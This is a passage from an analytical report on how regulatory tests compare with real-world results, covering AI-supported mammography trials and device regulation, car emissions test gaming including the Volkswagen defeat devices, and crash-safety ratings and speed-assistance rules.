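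A maker has no reason to recall a device that works as described but makes no difference to patients. Finding out whether a device helps patients requires comparing those treated with it to those treated without it.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, compared AI-supported breast screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the way radiologists read the scans.

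The first results were good for hospitals. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and a later analysis showed that screening found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). It is harder to judge how much the extra detections benefit patients, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have made the woman ill, and treating those does harm.

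The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial tested whether the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than the rate without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed because the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described this as a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

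Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. This percentage, the sensitivity, is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detection did not increase false alarms.

With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates imply the following approximate numbers:

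| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 76 more |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 11 fewer |

The two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers detected would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found later, when treatment is harder, and others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity counts both kinds as successes, so software could improve its score by finding more harmless cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, which is encouraging, though the researchers reported this difference only descriptively.

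The MASAI trial did not measure whether fewer women died, which is the benefit that matters most, but used a substitute measure. Its results are still far stronger evidence than accuracy on stored scans, because the trial followed patients and compared them with others who had standard care. European law did not require the software's maker to wait for those results, and the software, Transpara, was already on sale in Europe when the trial began.

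Transpara also has FDA clearance, but Abulibdeh and colleagues seem to have missed MASAI in their count, since they list no trial run entirely in one country outside the United States.

### The case for clearance by equivalence

Most new devices are modest variations on older ones, and a large trial for each would delay improvements while doctors learned little from it. Shapiro defends equivalence as the right approach for most devices. The FDA also says that the principles of safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision. When Lee and colleagues published their findings, a health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers but remained committed to safe and effective devices.

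The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could keep beneficial tools from patients and discourage investment. Its members include device makers, but the harm from delay is real, because if a tool does prevent deaths, patients die while its maker waits for permission to sell it.

Outcome trials are also slow and large. MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its main result. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose compulsory trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance, but that would be far too few for a screening tool. At MASAI's rates, a trial with 1,000 women in each group would average fewer than two interval cancers per group.

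Software may change several times during such a trial, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that the version under test may be obsolete by the end. This is a good reason not to repeat the trial for every update, but a weaker reason not to run one at all. Once a trial has shown that AI triage of mammograms works, the maker can test each new version and the trial version on the same stored scans. Showing that a new version is equivalent to the original is much more persuasive when there is evidence that the original benefits patients. The comparison should always be with the original, because if each version could be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points.

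The benefit of a device also depends on how a hospital uses it. In the MASAI trial, riskier scans still went to two radiologists. A hospital that bought the same software but had only one radiologist read each scan would save more time, but could not rely on the trial's results. Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. A maker cannot control everything a hospital does, but it can test its product in the kind of use it advertises.

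### Monitoring after sale and insurers' demands

Regulators can clear a device without a long delay and still require evidence. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Patients would get the product early, and the maker would have a strong reason to finish the study.

Ordinary monitoring after sale is less useful for this purpose because it relies on people reporting faults. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse events and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no matching report for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Searching by name may have missed some reports, but even a perfect database would contain few complaints about a device that worked properly and did not help patients, because doctors would have no incident to report.

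Hospitals could collect better evidence if they adopted a device in random order, the same way the FDA could introduce its Voluntary Improvement Program. If 10 of 20 hospitals, chosen at random, started using the stroke software a year before the rest, the group could compare how well patients recovered at the two sets of hospitals during that year.

Insurers could make such studies worthwhile by paying only for devices with evidence of benefit. In Germany, public health insurers pay for certain health apps whose makers have shown a positive effect on care. A maker can get a provisional listing, usually for a year, while it gathers evidence. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, American payment policies tend to cover cleared devices regardless of evidence on outcomes, so investors care more about clearance than about benefit. They want Medicare and private insurers to change these policies.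 Insurers have less influence when a hospital buys software from its own budget to save staff time, as it might with a tool that cuts reading workload by 44%.

### FDA policy in late 2026

An AI device can reach the American market through the 510(k) route without a trial that measures patient outcomes. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, even for high-risk technologies. The premarket approval route does require clinical evidence.

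The FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October include finalising its January 2025 draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage those devices throughout their life, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency also plans to issue draft guidance on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content.

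In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice. The FDA's framework grades a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber of Commerce supports using a refined version to set expectations for evidence. The FDA could use such a scale to reserve outcome trials for the products that most need them. Software that starts treatment by itself would need much stronger evidence than software that drafts a letter for a doctor to check.

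### Device law and the AI Act

The AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. From 2 August 2028, the maker of such a device will therefore have to satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical benefit, and the AI Act, which sets rules on data, logs and human oversight.

Medical device makers wanted a single route through device law. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed moving product laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026). Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly to products in Section B, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes rules under the product's own law. The political agreement of 7 May left medical devices under the high-risk rules, and MedTech Europe, the makers' association, complained about this in *AI Act deal lands*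 (2026). The agreement exempted machinery from direct application of the Act. For other products, the Commission can limit the AI Act where the sector's own law has similar requirements for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. The amendments became law in July.

The debate has since moved to a separate reform of device law. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would make device rules the primary framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council must also agree before the reform can become law, so AI devices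 remain under the AI Act for now.

In a September press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned against removing medical devices from the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing and MedTech Europe's members pay for it, so both groups have a financial interest in the outcome.

The reform need not weaken the requirement of clinical benefit, which comes from device law. But patients could lose the AI Act's specific rules on representative data unless device law gains an equivalent. A skin-cancer detector might help patients on average but miss more cancers on dark skin, and existing trials often would not show this. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, only nine reported results for any subgroup, and three reported them by race or ethnicity.

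## Car emissions: results in the laboratory and on the road

Regulators can rarely compare a medical device's approval tests with its effect on patients. Cars are easier to check, because anyone can divide the fuel they buy by the distance they drive. Such records now cover millions of European cars, which emit much more carbon dioxide (CO2) on the road than in the official test.

A car's CO2 emissions warm the climate and rise in proportion to the fuel it burns, so drivers have some financial reason to want less of them. Cars also emit nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs of people near the road, but drivers cannot see these gases and pay nothing for emitting them.

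### How a car passes the laboratory test

Before a new model goes on sale in the EU, a national authority approves a sample car, and the approval covers every car of that model. A technician drives the sample on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. One such schedule, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), took about 20 minutes and averaged 34 km/h. The EU began to replace it in 2017. Because every car follows the same schedule, buyers can compare the results of different cars.

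A car on rollers meets no wind, so the rollers must imitate the resistance it would meet on a road. The maker lets the car coast on a track, times how quickly it slows down, and uses the results to supply figures for this resistance, called road-load coefficients. Under the NEDC, makers could lawfully use low-resistance tyres and a very smooth track. They could also charge the battery before the test, leave the air conditioning off, and declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the one the laboratory measured. Makers could do all this without making a false statement, and it did not reduce emissions on the road.

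### The gap from 2001 to 2017

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, compared cars' official emissions figures with real ones in a series of reports. It expressed the gap between them as a percentage of the official figure, so a car rated at 100 g/km that emits 139 g/km has a gap of 39%.

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The largest source was a Dutch fuel-card company with 356,000 cars. Others included surveys, magazines' test drives and Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their mileage and every tank of fuel. The study averaged private and company cars separately and weighted the two groups equally, since each made up about half of the market. The average gap between laboratory and road results grew from 8% for cars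 from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017.

Their estimates from the Spritmonitor data show what this did to the EU's apparent progress:

| Year | Official average (g CO2/km) | Estimated average on the road (g CO2/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

The EU adopted binding CO2 targets in 2009. Over the next eight years, average emissions fell by 27 g/km in official tests but by about 9 g/km on the road, roughly a third as much.

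Drivers who log every tank may not be typical, but that would explain the growth of the gap only if they had become less typical each year. A German survey designed to represent the whole population gave similar results. The ICCT's latest series, which uses updated Spritmonitor data, starts lower, at 4%, but still reaches 37% for cars registered in 2016.

Preparation for the test explains the growth in the gap better than changes in driving do. The gap tended to jump when a maker redesigned a model and needed new approval for it. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that road-load coefficients accounted for more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory accounted for more than half. The estimates come from separate studies and may overlap. Newer technology also contributed, since systems that switch off the engine at a standstill save more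 fuel in the test than in ordinary driving.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. Carmakers had met that year's target two years early and the next one was not due until 2020, so they had less to gain from lower official figures. This is what we would expect from Goodhart's law. But Tietge and colleagues suggest that carmakers may also have run out of loopholes or feared closer scrutiny. Sales of diesels, which have larger gaps, were also falling.

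### The new test cycle

The replacement, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), is longer and faster and has stricter rules for preparing the car. It made the official figures much more realistic. For cars registered in 2018, the average gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one, according to *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026).

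Since 2021 new cars have also had to carry meters that record fuel use and distance driven. Díaz and colleagues analysed meter data from about 8 million cars. For cars with combustion engines, including hybrids that cannot be plugged in, the gap was 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Spritmonitor's figure for 2023 was only 12%, probably because its users mostly drive private cars. Companies register around 60% of new cars, and drivers who don't pay for their own fuel have less reason to save it.

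The gap also varied by make, from 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat. Two cars rated at 120 g/km could therefore emit about 131 and 151 g/km on the road. Part of the difference may come from who drives each make and where, but a buyer comparing the labels would see the same figure for both cars.

Between 2018 and 2023, official average emissions for all new cars fell by 28%, while the estimated real average fell by 15%. Without battery-electric and other zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the real one by 1%, so almost all the real reduction came from selling electric cars.

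### Volkswagen and the ban on defeat devices

A carmaker that coasts its car on smooth tyres improves the test result without changing how the car behaves. Volkswagen, however, wrote software that made its diesels behave differently during the test so that they met the nitrogen oxide limits.

The ICCT commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments on board. In May 2014 the researchers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it harder to argue that no diesel could meet it on the road.

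American regulators asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars and still found high emissions. In September 2015, with approval of its 2016 models at stake, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a "defeat device".

Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A car on rollers can reach 100 km/h without anyone steering, which rarely happens for long on a road. When the readings matched the conditions of a laboratory test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

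Other makers relied on a vague exception in the law. The EU bans devices that weaken emission controls in normal use, but allows them where they are needed to protect the engine from damage and keep the car safe. Many makers programmed diesels to clean their exhaust less in cold or hot weather, and argued that full cleaning would clog or wear out parts of the engine. The old test took place between 20 and 30 °C, so it did not reveal the difference.

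In December 2020, the EU Court of Justice rejected this reading in case C-693/18. It held that clogging and wear do not justify a defeat device, because the exception covers only sudden damage that endangers people in the car as they drive. The Court also held that software that improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device even if the same improvement sometimes occurs on the road.

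In July 2022 the Court ruled on Volkswagen diesels that fully cleaned their exhaust only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C. The company had introduced this setting in the update meant to remove its original cheating software. Germany and Austria are colder than 15 °C for much of the year. The Court held that the exception can never cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year.

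| Practice | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful optimisation | Coasting the car on low-resistance tyres | Stricter rules for the test |
| Exploiting vague text | Weakening emission controls in cool weather "to protect the engine" | Exact wording, or a court ruling |
| Fraud | Recognising the test and hiding the software from regulators | Tests the car cannot recognise, and penalties |

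Lawful optimisation and fraud both exploited the gap between the laboratory test and driving on the road, whereas the weather settings exploited a vaguely worded exception in the law. Legislators wrote the exception in 2007, so carmakers could use their own reading of it for 13 years before the Court ruled. Exploiting vague text can be hard to distinguish from fraud, since a firm may adopt a reading it knows is implausible.

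### The plug-in hybrid formula

A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that its owner can charge from a socket. The laboratory measures its emissions while the battery is draining (*B*) and after it has run down (*E*). The official figure is a weighted average:

official CO2 = *U* × *B* + (1 − *U*) × *E*

The weight *U*, called the utility factor, is the share of driving that the regulation assumes will be electric. It rises with the car's electric range.

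Official emissions figures for plug-in hybrids were based on the assumption that drivers covered 84% of their distance on electricity, but the real share was 27%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds*. Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits nothing on its battery and 160 g/km on its engine. With 84% electric driving, its average is 0.16 × 160, or about 26 g/km. With 27%, it is 0.73 × 160, or about 117 g/km, which is more than four times as much, solely because the electric share is lower.

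Drivers who rarely plug in are only part of the reason. A policy brief from Öko-Institut and two other German research institutes analysed meter data from about a million plug-in hybrids. Even in battery-draining mode, the cars burned an average of 2.8 litres per 100 km because the engine often ran too. Cars whose owners charged them diligently still used at least that much. Across all driving, the average was 5.9 litres, compared with 7.0 for new combustion cars.

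Díaz and colleagues found that the average gap for plug-in hybrids rose from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 401% for those registered in 2023. For cars registered in 2024, data released this September appear in Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Plug-in hybrids averaged 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km officially, while conventional cars averaged 169 g/km on the road. Transport & Environment campaigns against plug-in hybrids, but the data come from the European Environment Agency. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that the 2024 figures cover 220,000 cars. Samples for the newest cars are always the smallest and may include too many expensive models that send their data automatically, so the size of the gap is more certain than its exact rate of growth.

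The formula can save makers a lot of money. If the average CO2 emissions of a maker's new cars exceed its target, it pays €95 per excess g/km for every car it registered that year. Suppose a maker registers a million new cars in a year, a tenth of them plug-in hybrids, and just meets its target. If each hybrid counted as 145 g/km instead of 24, the maker's average would rise by 12.1 g/km and it would owe about €1.15 billion.

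The ICCT calculated that an average shortfall of 99 g/km amounts to about 24 tonnes of CO2 per car over an assumed lifetime of 240,000 km. For the hybrids registered from 2021 to 2025, the total is about 100 million tonnes that the EU counted as saved, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

The EU began to correct the formula in 2025 by assuming less electric driving for a given range. Öko-Institut and its partners estimated the gap that would remain under each version if it applied to the cars in their data. The last column converts their estimates into a rating for a car that emits 140 g/km on the road:

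| Version of the formula | Average gap | Official rating (g CO2/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | Over 300% | Under 35 |
| 2025 | About 100% | About 70 |
| Planned for 2027 | About 40% | About 100 |
| Needed to match combustion cars | About 20% | About 117 |

The next correction was due on 29 November 2026. The day before, the European Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). These cars would keep the 2025 version of the formula, and from 2030 the Commission would update the formula regularly from real-world data. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. A committee vote is due on 8 December, according to *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post.

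The Commission argues that the delay gives carmakers time to invest in better hybrids and encourages longer electric ranges. More range probably leads to more electric driving, but the formula already gives long-range cars a lower emissions rating for that reason. The delay would add a second reward that does not depend on how people drive.

### Who gains when makers game the test

Buyers seem to lose money when official figures are wrong. Tietge and colleagues estimated that the gap between laboratory and road results cost an average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel. Transport & Environment's *Smoke screen* put the hidden cost of an average plug-in hybrid at €500 a year.

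These estimates compare a driver's bills with what the label led them to expect. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) instead compares buyers' situation with what it would have been if carmakers had met the targets honestly. In its economic model, gaming hurts buyers by misleading them about which car to choose, but it is cheaper than real improvement, and competition passes some of the saving on to buyers. In simulations based on the European car market, buyers were better off with gaming over a wide range of assumptions, even when the ratings misled them. According to Reynaert and Sallee's summary for the Cato Institute, the effect on prices was often about ten times the harm from mistaken choices.

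An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that meeting a strict target honestly adds €600 to a car's price and saves €400 of fuel over the car's life, while gaming the test adds €100 and saves no fuel. Honest compliance then costs the buyer €200 overall, and gaming costs her €100. If the false rating also leads her to pick a slightly less suitable car, at a cost of €20, gaming still leaves her €80 better off. But a car that met the target honestly would have emitted 10 g/km less, or two tonnes less over 200,000 km. If each tonne does €100 of damage, gaming costs other people €200, which is more than the €80 the buyer gains.

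The result depends on how strict the target is. If the honest technology had saved €800 in fuel, the buyer would have gained €200 from it, so gaming would have left the buyer worse off. Buyers also gain nothing from gaming if makers keep the savings as profit.

The EU adopted the targets to protect the climate, and most people harmed by climate change did not buy these cars. An assessor who judged the cars by their benefit to buyers might therefore have approved of the gaming. Volkswagen's customers also liked driving their cars, while people on the pavement breathed the exhaust. In both cases the test failed, but the legal requirement was still a better guide than customer satisfaction.

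Competition also gives carmakers a strong incentive to game the test. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that a policy of this kind roughly triples a single firm's gain from gaming when all its rivals are honest. A carmaker that reports realistic figures has to spend more to reach the same target.

### Road tests and on-board meters

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began requiring road tests for nitrogen oxides, with portable instruments like those the American researchers used. The rules first applied to new models in September 2017 and allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, a multiple the EU later reduced. Roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded much lower emissions from diesels approved under these rules than from earlier ones. A road test is harder for software to recognise than a fixed cycle on rollers, although the rules still restrict the route, the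 temperature and the style of driving.

CO2 has no equivalent limit on the road. The ICCT called for one in 2017 and pointed to the United States, where independent checks of cars in use were routine and the gap had grown much less, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). The comparison suggests that such checks help, but American test rules and fuel labels also differ in other ways. National authorities in the EU must now also test cars in use to verify their official CO2 values, according to a European Commission report on real-world emissions. These checks can catch a manufacturer that submitted an unusually good sample car, but they rely on the WLTP, so they do not correct flaws in that test.

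On-board meters measure results on the road directly, and their data average out differences between drivers. Even so, the gap between official and on-road figures grew for both combustion cars and plug-in hybrids after the meters became compulsory. This is not surprising, because makers' targets still depend only on the official figures.

Díaz and colleagues recommend lowering a maker's future targets in proportion to any growth in its gap. If the gap grew from 18% to 22%, for example, the maker would have to cut its official average by about another 3%, which would cancel the gain from the wider gap. The Commission must assess such a mechanism by the end of 2026, for possible use from 2030. The mechanism would prevent further gaming but would use the existing gap as its baseline.

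If meter readings begin to affect fines, carmakers will have a reason to influence the readings. They build the meters and have supplied all the data published so far. Regulators could compare the readings with fuel-card records, much as an auditor could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its output of implants. The fuel meters would not have exposed Volkswagen, because they do not measure nitrogen oxides. The EU's Euro 7 standard, which began to apply to new car models on 29 November, requires cars to monitor nitrogen oxides as well.

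## Car safety: crash ratings and compulsory speed warnings

A weak car body, unlike a dirty exhaust, can kill the person who bought the car, so buyers have a reason to care about crash safety. Organisations in several countries publish crash-test ratings. Governments also set minimum safety standards for every new car, but the law doesn't reward makers for exceeding them. Makers benefit from a better rating only if enough buyers look at it.

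### The small-overlap test of 2012

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research organisation, has rated cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor since 1995. In its original test, 40% of the car's front hits a barrier. By 2012 nearly every model had a good rating, but drivers still died in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars were "small overlap" crashes, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). In such a crash, a front corner hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle, and the impact mostly misses the structure meant to absorb it.

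IIHS therefore began crashing cars into a rigid barrier at 64 km/h so that only 25% of the front, on the driver's side, hit the barrier. Claims Journal (2012) reported the first results, for 11 luxury and near-luxury cars that were all legal to sell. Two were rated good and one acceptable, while models from Mercedes-Benz, Audi and Lexus were rated poor.

Some buyers seem to have responded to the ratings. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, asked American dealers about the Volvo S60, one of the two cars rated good. S60 sales were 41% higher in the week after the announcement than in the week before, but the week before was unusually slow. Compared with the week before that, sales rose 16%. Over this longer period, total Volvo sales fell and the S60's share of them grew from 30% to 39%. The survey did not cover rival makes, and a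 discount could have had the same effect.

In response, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by June 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

### The passenger's side

The test used only the driver's side, so IIHS checked whether the improvements also protected the person in the next seat. Its engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side instead. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) lists the results:

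| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure 33 cm further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side. The door also opened, so a passenger could have been thrown out. The RAV4 and the Rogue looked asymmetrical once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also performed much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers used thicker or stronger metal on the driver's side only.

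Some of the differences have innocent explanations. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car, and the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between tests. The Encore's body held up equally well on both sides, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) nevertheless concluded that weaker structure on the passenger's side was the main reason for the lower ratings.

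Another check suggests that the test shaped the design. IIHS also ran its older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Carmakers sell many of the same models in right-hand-drive countries, where testers crash that side in the older test. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had no such reason to strengthen both sides against it. Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4's passenger side did well in the older test and poorly in the small-overlap test, which testers had not been running on that side.

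Calling this cheating would be a little unfair. IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller told Green Car Reports that quick fixes on one side were better in the short term than delaying improvements entirely.

IIHS launched a passenger-side test in October 2017, 16 months after publishing the study. It also required a good or acceptable result for its top 2018 award, as The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reported. Ten midsize cars earned good ratings in the first round, and none had a marginal or poor structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

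### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

Better ratings go with fewer deaths, which would not be the case if carmakers had only learned to pass the test. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number in police-recorded frontal crashes. They adjusted for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of cars rated good on the driver-side test were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though the 5% could be due to chance.

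American crash records do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include all frontal crashes. IIHS argues that the benefit must be much larger in the crashes the test imitates. If small-overlap crashes cause about a quarter of frontal deaths and the whole benefit occurs in them, cars rated good would have to prevent roughly half of those deaths. That seems like a lot, so the stronger bodies may also help in other crashes, or the better-rated cars may differ in other ways. One possible difference is seat belt use, because people in lower-rated cars wear belts less often and the study did not list belt use among its adjustments.

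Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, separated people who wore belts from those who did not. For each test, they compared deaths per registered vehicle in good cars with deaths in all lower-rated cars. They then estimated how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had stayed where it was at the start:

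lives saved = *D* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*)

*D* is the number of deaths in a year, *E* is the reduction in the death rate associated with a good rating, *G* is the share of cars rated good that year, and *G*₀ is the share at the start. Suppose 1,000 people die, the death rate is 20% lower in cars rated good, and the share of those cars has risen from 10% to 60%. The formula then gives about 114 lives saved.

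The total for the five tests from 1999 to 2024 was 48,352 lives saved. The original 40% test accounted for 24,920 of them, the driver-side small-overlap test for about 3,600 and the passenger-side test for only 185. Among people wearing belts, a good passenger-side rating was associated with a death rate only 3% lower. The researchers appear to have counted everyone in the front seats, most of whom are drivers, so the 3% figure probably understates the benefit to passengers.

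The total depends on crediting the tests with every improvement in the ratings. When the American road safety agency estimated the effects of individual technologies in 2024, it did not credit later improvements to any testing programme, because it had already counted many of those improvements. IIHS was also evaluating its own work, and its estimate did not adjust for drivers' age or vehicles' weight.

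Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) found lower death rates in cars rated better on the original test, but not in every group of vehicles. In head-on collisions between vehicles of the same type, the driver of the vehicle rated good had 74% lower odds of dying than the driver of the one rated poor (95% confidence interval: 28% to 91%).

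Even if the true total were half of IIHS's estimate, the ratings would have saved tens of thousands of lives. Carmakers could game the small-overlap test, but the cheapest way to pass it was to put stronger metal in front of the driver, which also made the driver safer in a real crash. By contrast, they could improve their emissions results by using smooth tyres in the test, which did nothing to reduce emissions on the road.

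### Intelligent Speed Assistance

Crash ratings work partly because buyers want to protect themselves. In a survey by Brake, a British road safety charity, 66% of drivers were willing to pay more for features that protect them and their passengers. A device that discourages speeding also protects pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys.

The EU made such a device compulsory. All new cars have needed Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) since 7 July 2024, according to RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*. ISA finds the speed limit using a camera, map data or both, shows it to the driver and reacts when the car exceeds it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets the maker choose among four reactions:

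| Reaction | How it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing symbol, then a sound | The symbol flashes within 1.5 seconds and the sound follows after 3 to 6 seconds, sooner at higher speeds | The sound lasts at most 5 seconds |
| Flashing symbol, then the accelerator pedal | The pedal vibrates or pushes back after the same delay as the sound | At most 12 seconds |
| Accelerator pedal alone | The pedal pushes back within 1.5 seconds | At most 20 seconds |
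| Speed control | The car reduces engine power within 1.5 seconds to bring the speed down to the limit | The driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder |

These options differ a good deal in practice. A driver who does a steady 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone hears a warning sound after four seconds, and it lasts at most five seconds. If she stays at that speed, the car need not sound again until something changes, such as a lower speed limit. With speed control, the car would slow down unless she kept overriding it.

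The driver must be able to switch ISA off, fully or in part. It comes back on whenever someone starts the car, although the manufacturer may require that the driver's door has also been opened. Switching it back on must not take more steps than switching it off, but the regulation sets no minimum number of steps for switching it off. The motoring journalist Schwarzer writes in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* that one tap on the speed-limit symbol switches it off in a Tesla.

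The warning sound is probably the cheapest option. New cars already have a display and a loudspeaker, so the maker mostly needs to add software. A pedal that pushes back needs a mechanism to move it. Speed control can use the electronics that already regulate the engine, but it takes more testing and may annoy buyers more. A maker can therefore comply with the regulation at little expense by choosing a short sound and an easy off switch, which lets customers silence the device at the start of each trip.

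In its preamble, the European Commission calls for methods that are "comparably safe and effective", but accepts that nobody could assess their effectiveness in real driving until many cars had them. The drafting therefore has a gap, because the Commission gave carmakers a choice of methods before it knew whether they were comparable.

### How accurately ISA reads speed limits

Drivers are more likely to silence a warning that is often wrong. To approve an intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system, testers drive about 400 km on public roads, with at least a quarter of the distance each on urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar roads. At least 15% of the drive is in darkness. The system must have the right speed limit for 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road. The manufacturer agrees the route with the testers and the approval authority,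 who are supposed to avoid extreme choices.

Measuring accuracy by distance gives little weight to short zones. Suppose a 400 km route includes 100 km of urban roads, with 50 school zones of 400 m each. The zones add up to 20 km, so a system that misread the limit in every zone but made no other mistakes would still pass, because it would be right for exactly 80% of the urban distance and 95% of the total.

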